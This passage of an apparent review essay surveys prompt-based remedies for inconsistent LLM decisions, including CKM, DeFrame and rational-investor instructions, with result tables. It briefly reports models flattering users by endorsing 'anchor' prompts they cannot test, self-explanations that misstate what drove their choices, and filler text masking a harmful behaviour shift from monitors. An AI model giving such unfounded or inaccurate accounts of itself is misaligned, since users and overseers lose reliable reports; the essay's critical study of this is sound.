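Lee and Park also consider whether CKM works only by narrowing what a model can say. They reason that narrowing should raise similarity and lower the flip rate together, and report that they did not find this pattern. Across 23 models, however, higher similarity went with lower flip rates (rank correlation −0.40, p = 0.06), which slightly favours the narrowing explanation. They mistakenly say that narrowing would produce a positive correlation.

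Their stronger reply is that the shams also narrowed the output, yet had flip rates of 8.2%, 11.6% and 41.9%, all above the unframed level. The sham with times and places had the highest rate. Lee and Park suggest that such details lead the model to reconsider, but they haven't tested this. This reply also depends on whether the conditions followed the same protocol, which is unclear for the shams too. The note describes them as single-turn, but each has 3,840 records, four times as many as one answer per repeat would produce.

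Lee and Park state that consistency is not quality and that CKM may make models agree on a mistake. This danger is greatest with carry-over. If a model gives good advice in 80% of fresh conversations, two independent answers will disagree 32% of the time, which warns the user that something is wrong. If the model always repeats its first answer, the disagreement disappears, but 20% of users still get bad advice. Lee and Park also disclose that one of them has applied for patents on parts of CKM, including the separation into categories, which gives that author a financial interest in the result. However, the paper reports many of the figures that weaken its case.

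### Restating, sorting and weighing evidence

CKM asks a model to repeat the relevant facts and sort them at the same time. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested these steps separately on three open Qwen models. In their 500 scenarios, two sources disagree about something, such as where an item is. One source might have been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in only four. The researchers swapped the two track records and measured how much the model's choices changed. They also swapped the order of the text, which should make no difference.

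Each model answered the original prompt and four longer versions. The first added irrelevant material, the second restated the relevant facts in prose, the third arranged those facts by source, and the last added a rule for weighing evidence. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points.

| Prompt | Effect of text order, Qwen3.5-27B | Effect of text order, Qwen3.6-27B | Effect of track record, Qwen3.5-27B | Effect of track record, Qwen3.6-27B |
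|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8 | 26.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant material | 16.0 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated | 6.6 | 3.3 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts arranged by source | 2.1 | 2.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Weighing rule added | 1.7 | 1.4 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The irrelevant material alone produced well over half of the total fall in the order effect. Without this control, researchers might have credited all of the improvement to better-organised facts. Arranging the facts by source added little to restating them. The further fall in the order effect was statistically significant for only one of the two models, and neither model became significantly more sensitive to track records. The weighing rule, by contrast, had a large effect on how much weight the models gave to track records.

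The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, responded differently. All four longer prompts made it more sensitive to text order, and none made it take track records into account. These tests cover one family of models and do not use CKM's categories, but they suggest that part of CKM's effect might have come from repeating the facts, or simply adding text, which could make answers more alike without any sorting.

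Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can label information correctly but not use the label when choosing. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but its choices never changed when the records were swapped. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and always changed its choice when they were swapped. Getting a model to label "she must have forgotten" as a guess therefore does not ensure that it will give the guess less weight.

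### A deliberate second look

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses this distinction to design a remedy for models' sensitivity to wording in questions about social groups. For example, a model might respond differently to the stereotype that men are more rational than women when it is reworded to say that women are more emotional than men. The method has the model answer the question, rewrite the question with the opposite emphasis, write a short guideline for treating both versions fairly, and then revise its answer.

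The measure of wording sensitivity is

framing gap = average bias with positive wording − average bias with negative wording

BBQ tests models for social stereotypes, and a score above zero means that the answers follow the stereotype. On its disability questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 with positive wording and 28.1 with negative wording, a gap of −41.4 points. Reporting only the average of the two scores, 7.4, would hide most of the problem.

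Across eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the gap on BBQ by 92% and bias by 93%, compared with the same models without it. Lim and colleagues also compared it with earlier prompts that asked for fairness, step-by-step reasoning or a revised answer. Most of these reduced bias, but on some tests they left the gap as wide as before. DeFrame calls the model four times per question, while the earlier methods call it one to three times, so this comparison does not separate the benefit of the opposite wording from that of the extra calls.

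A further, more informative experiment added the steps one at a time. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column shows the average size of the gap across disability, gender and race, and the other columns come from a test of harmful replies.

| Steps | Gap on BBQ, points | Harmful replies | Gap in harmful replies, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.7% | 3.1 |
| Revise the answer | 2.7 | 2.9% | 2.4 |
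| Write a guideline, then revise | 2.3 | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| Consider the opposite wording as well | 1.2 | 1.7% | 1.7 |

Asking for a revision alone achieved about three quarters of the reduction on BBQ, but it widened the gender gap from 3.9 to 5.1 points. Writing a guideline first brought that gap down to 2.8, and considering the opposite wording lowered it only slightly further, to 2.5. Considering the opposite wording helped mainly with disability, where the gap fell from 3.4 points to 0.2.

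The BBQ questions in this experiment deliberately leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct reply is always "Unknown". A prompt that made a model say "Unknown" to everything would therefore score perfectly on both bias and the framing gap. BBQ also has questions that supply the information, and testing on those would show whether the model had become fairer or only more reluctant to answer. The framing gap is a difference between averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Measuring a flip rate for each pair of questions would reveal them.

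### Instructions to decide rationally

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tried a much simpler remedy. They gave 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 16 questions psychologists have used to study errors in human judgement. One question offers $1,000 and then a choice between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. Its counterpart offers $2,000 and then a choice between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the safe choice leaves $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe choice in the first and gamble in the second.

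The remedy was a sentence before the questions that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes to the investor, weighted by their probabilities). Adding this sentence to the prompt raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second result was significant only at the 10% level. Telling the models to think like ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preferences, so the content of the role seems to matter.

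Bini and colleagues also tried giving the models more detailed help on three questions about risk. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the errors. When they instead added a summary of common human errors and told the models to avoid them, rational answers fell by about 29 points and typical human answers rose by about 20. They suggest that the models had too much information to handle. Alternatively, describing the errors may have made them more likely. Testing a summary of the same length on an unrelated subject would help to distinguish these explanations.

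These scores only partly measure consistency. The study counts a model as rational only if it chooses the safe option in both versions of the money question. A model that gambled in both would also be consistent, and expected utility theory allows for people who like risk. Some of the 4.3-point gain may therefore come from models becoming more cautious rather than more consistent.

Telling a model to be careful or fair can also make it less consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested two judge models with a plainer prompt and with one that asked them to act as fair and unbiased evaluators and gave them step-by-step instructions. The models generally contradicted themselves more under the second prompt, especially on close questions, although the test had only ten questions. The open models tested on FRAGILE also changed their decisions more often after an instruction to be objective.

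Searching for the best wording may not help either. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that no version of a judging prompt was consistently better than the others across datasets. Rewordings closer in meaning to the original did not give steadier scores (a correlation of −0.11, not statistically significant). A prompt chosen because it was the steadiest on one set of questions therefore needs to be tested again on new ones.

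### Prompts that models vouch for

Users also share "anchor" prompts, which are supposed to keep a model honest and stable. One user posted a prompt meant to prevent deception, flattery, rumination and drift. The evidence was Grok's report that it had tried the prompt and that it worked. Claude reported that it could not confirm this but that its replies felt better. The user invited readers to try the prompt and share logs from before and after.

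A model's approval of a framing prompt is very weak evidence that the prompt works. The model has no access to its answers in other conversations, so any figure it gives for its own consistency is a guess. It may also agree with a user who plainly hopes for good news. Testing the prompt would require many fresh conversations with the prompt, without it, and with an unrelated prompt of the same length. Ding and colleagues used this kind of control to test their own anchor in long coding sessions.

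Models' explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the factor that models named as most important with the one inferred from their choices. In a hospital scenario with six factors, the two matched 64.4% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 56.0% for Qwen3-14B. Random guessing would match about 17% of the time, so the explanations contain some information, but they are often wrong. The text in CKM's reason slot may likewise not describe what determined the action. Bini and colleagues' finding that the "rational investor" sentence made models report more analytical thinking has the same weakness.

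### Which causes a prompt can reach

A prompt changes only the text that enters the model. Some causes of variation depend on that text, and others lie in the weights or the serving layer.

| Cause of variation | What a prompt can change | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | How strongly the model favours one decision | The draws themselves |
| Rounding and batch effects | The length of the answer, and so the number of near-ties | The order of the arithmetic |
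| Preferences for certain words or positions | Which words and order the model sees | The preferences themselves |
| Missing requirements | Whether the task states them | Conflicts between requirements |
| Long conversations | Which facts and instructions appear near the question | The effect of all the earlier text |
| Hidden instructions | Whether the user's own instructions are clear | What the provider adds |
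| A lower reasoning setting | Whether the model writes out some working | The provider's limit |
| Routing and token-selection faults | Nothing | The server or code that handles the request |
| Retraining | How the user asks the new version | The new weights |

Random draws matter most when a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. If it recommends phoning Minji 55% of the time and telling the teacher 45%, two runs will agree only about half the time. If the student adds that getting the slides tonight matters more than assigning blame, the model might recommend phoning Minji 95% of the time, and two runs would then agree about 90% of the time. This improvement is worth having because the student has supplied a real priority, but an instruction that pushed the model towards one option for no reason would raise agreement by the same amount.

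A shorter answer may reduce inconsistency caused by rounding differences. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being a near-tie that goes the other way in another run. A decision that comes after 50 tokens then has a 5% chance of following a different text, and one that comes after 500 tokens has a 39% chance. CKM puts the action after the facts, guesses and emotions, so the text has more opportunities to diverge before the decision. The trial's measure of action consistency does not support the idea that these extra steps make the decision more settled.

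A fixed format can stop accidental changes in labels or order from affecting a model's answer, but it does not remove the model's biases. If a model tends to pick the last option, a fixed order will bias every user's advice towards the same option. Changing that tendency would require working on the model's internals, as VALIGN does.

Written records are more promising when software loses part of a conversation. During the Claude Code fault in spring 2026, the model repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning. A user who kept a short list of facts and decisions and pasted it back in would have replaced some of what was missing. State carry-over could serve this purpose, provided that someone first checks the record for errors, which would otherwise be carried over too.

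No prompt could have moved a misrouted request to the right server in August 2025, or restored a likely token that faulty code had already discarded. After retraining, a new prompt may bring back the old behaviour, but a prompt that used to work can also stop working, as when GPT-4 stopped following the instruction to think step by step. A prompt may also make a change in behaviour harder to notice. In Kaplan's experiments, meaningless filler before the answer seemed to hide part of a harmful shift.

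State carry-over creates the same difficulty for anyone monitoring a service. If the software shows September's model the answer from March, the model may repeat it even when it would otherwise answer differently. To detect drift, a monitor has to ask the question again in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer.
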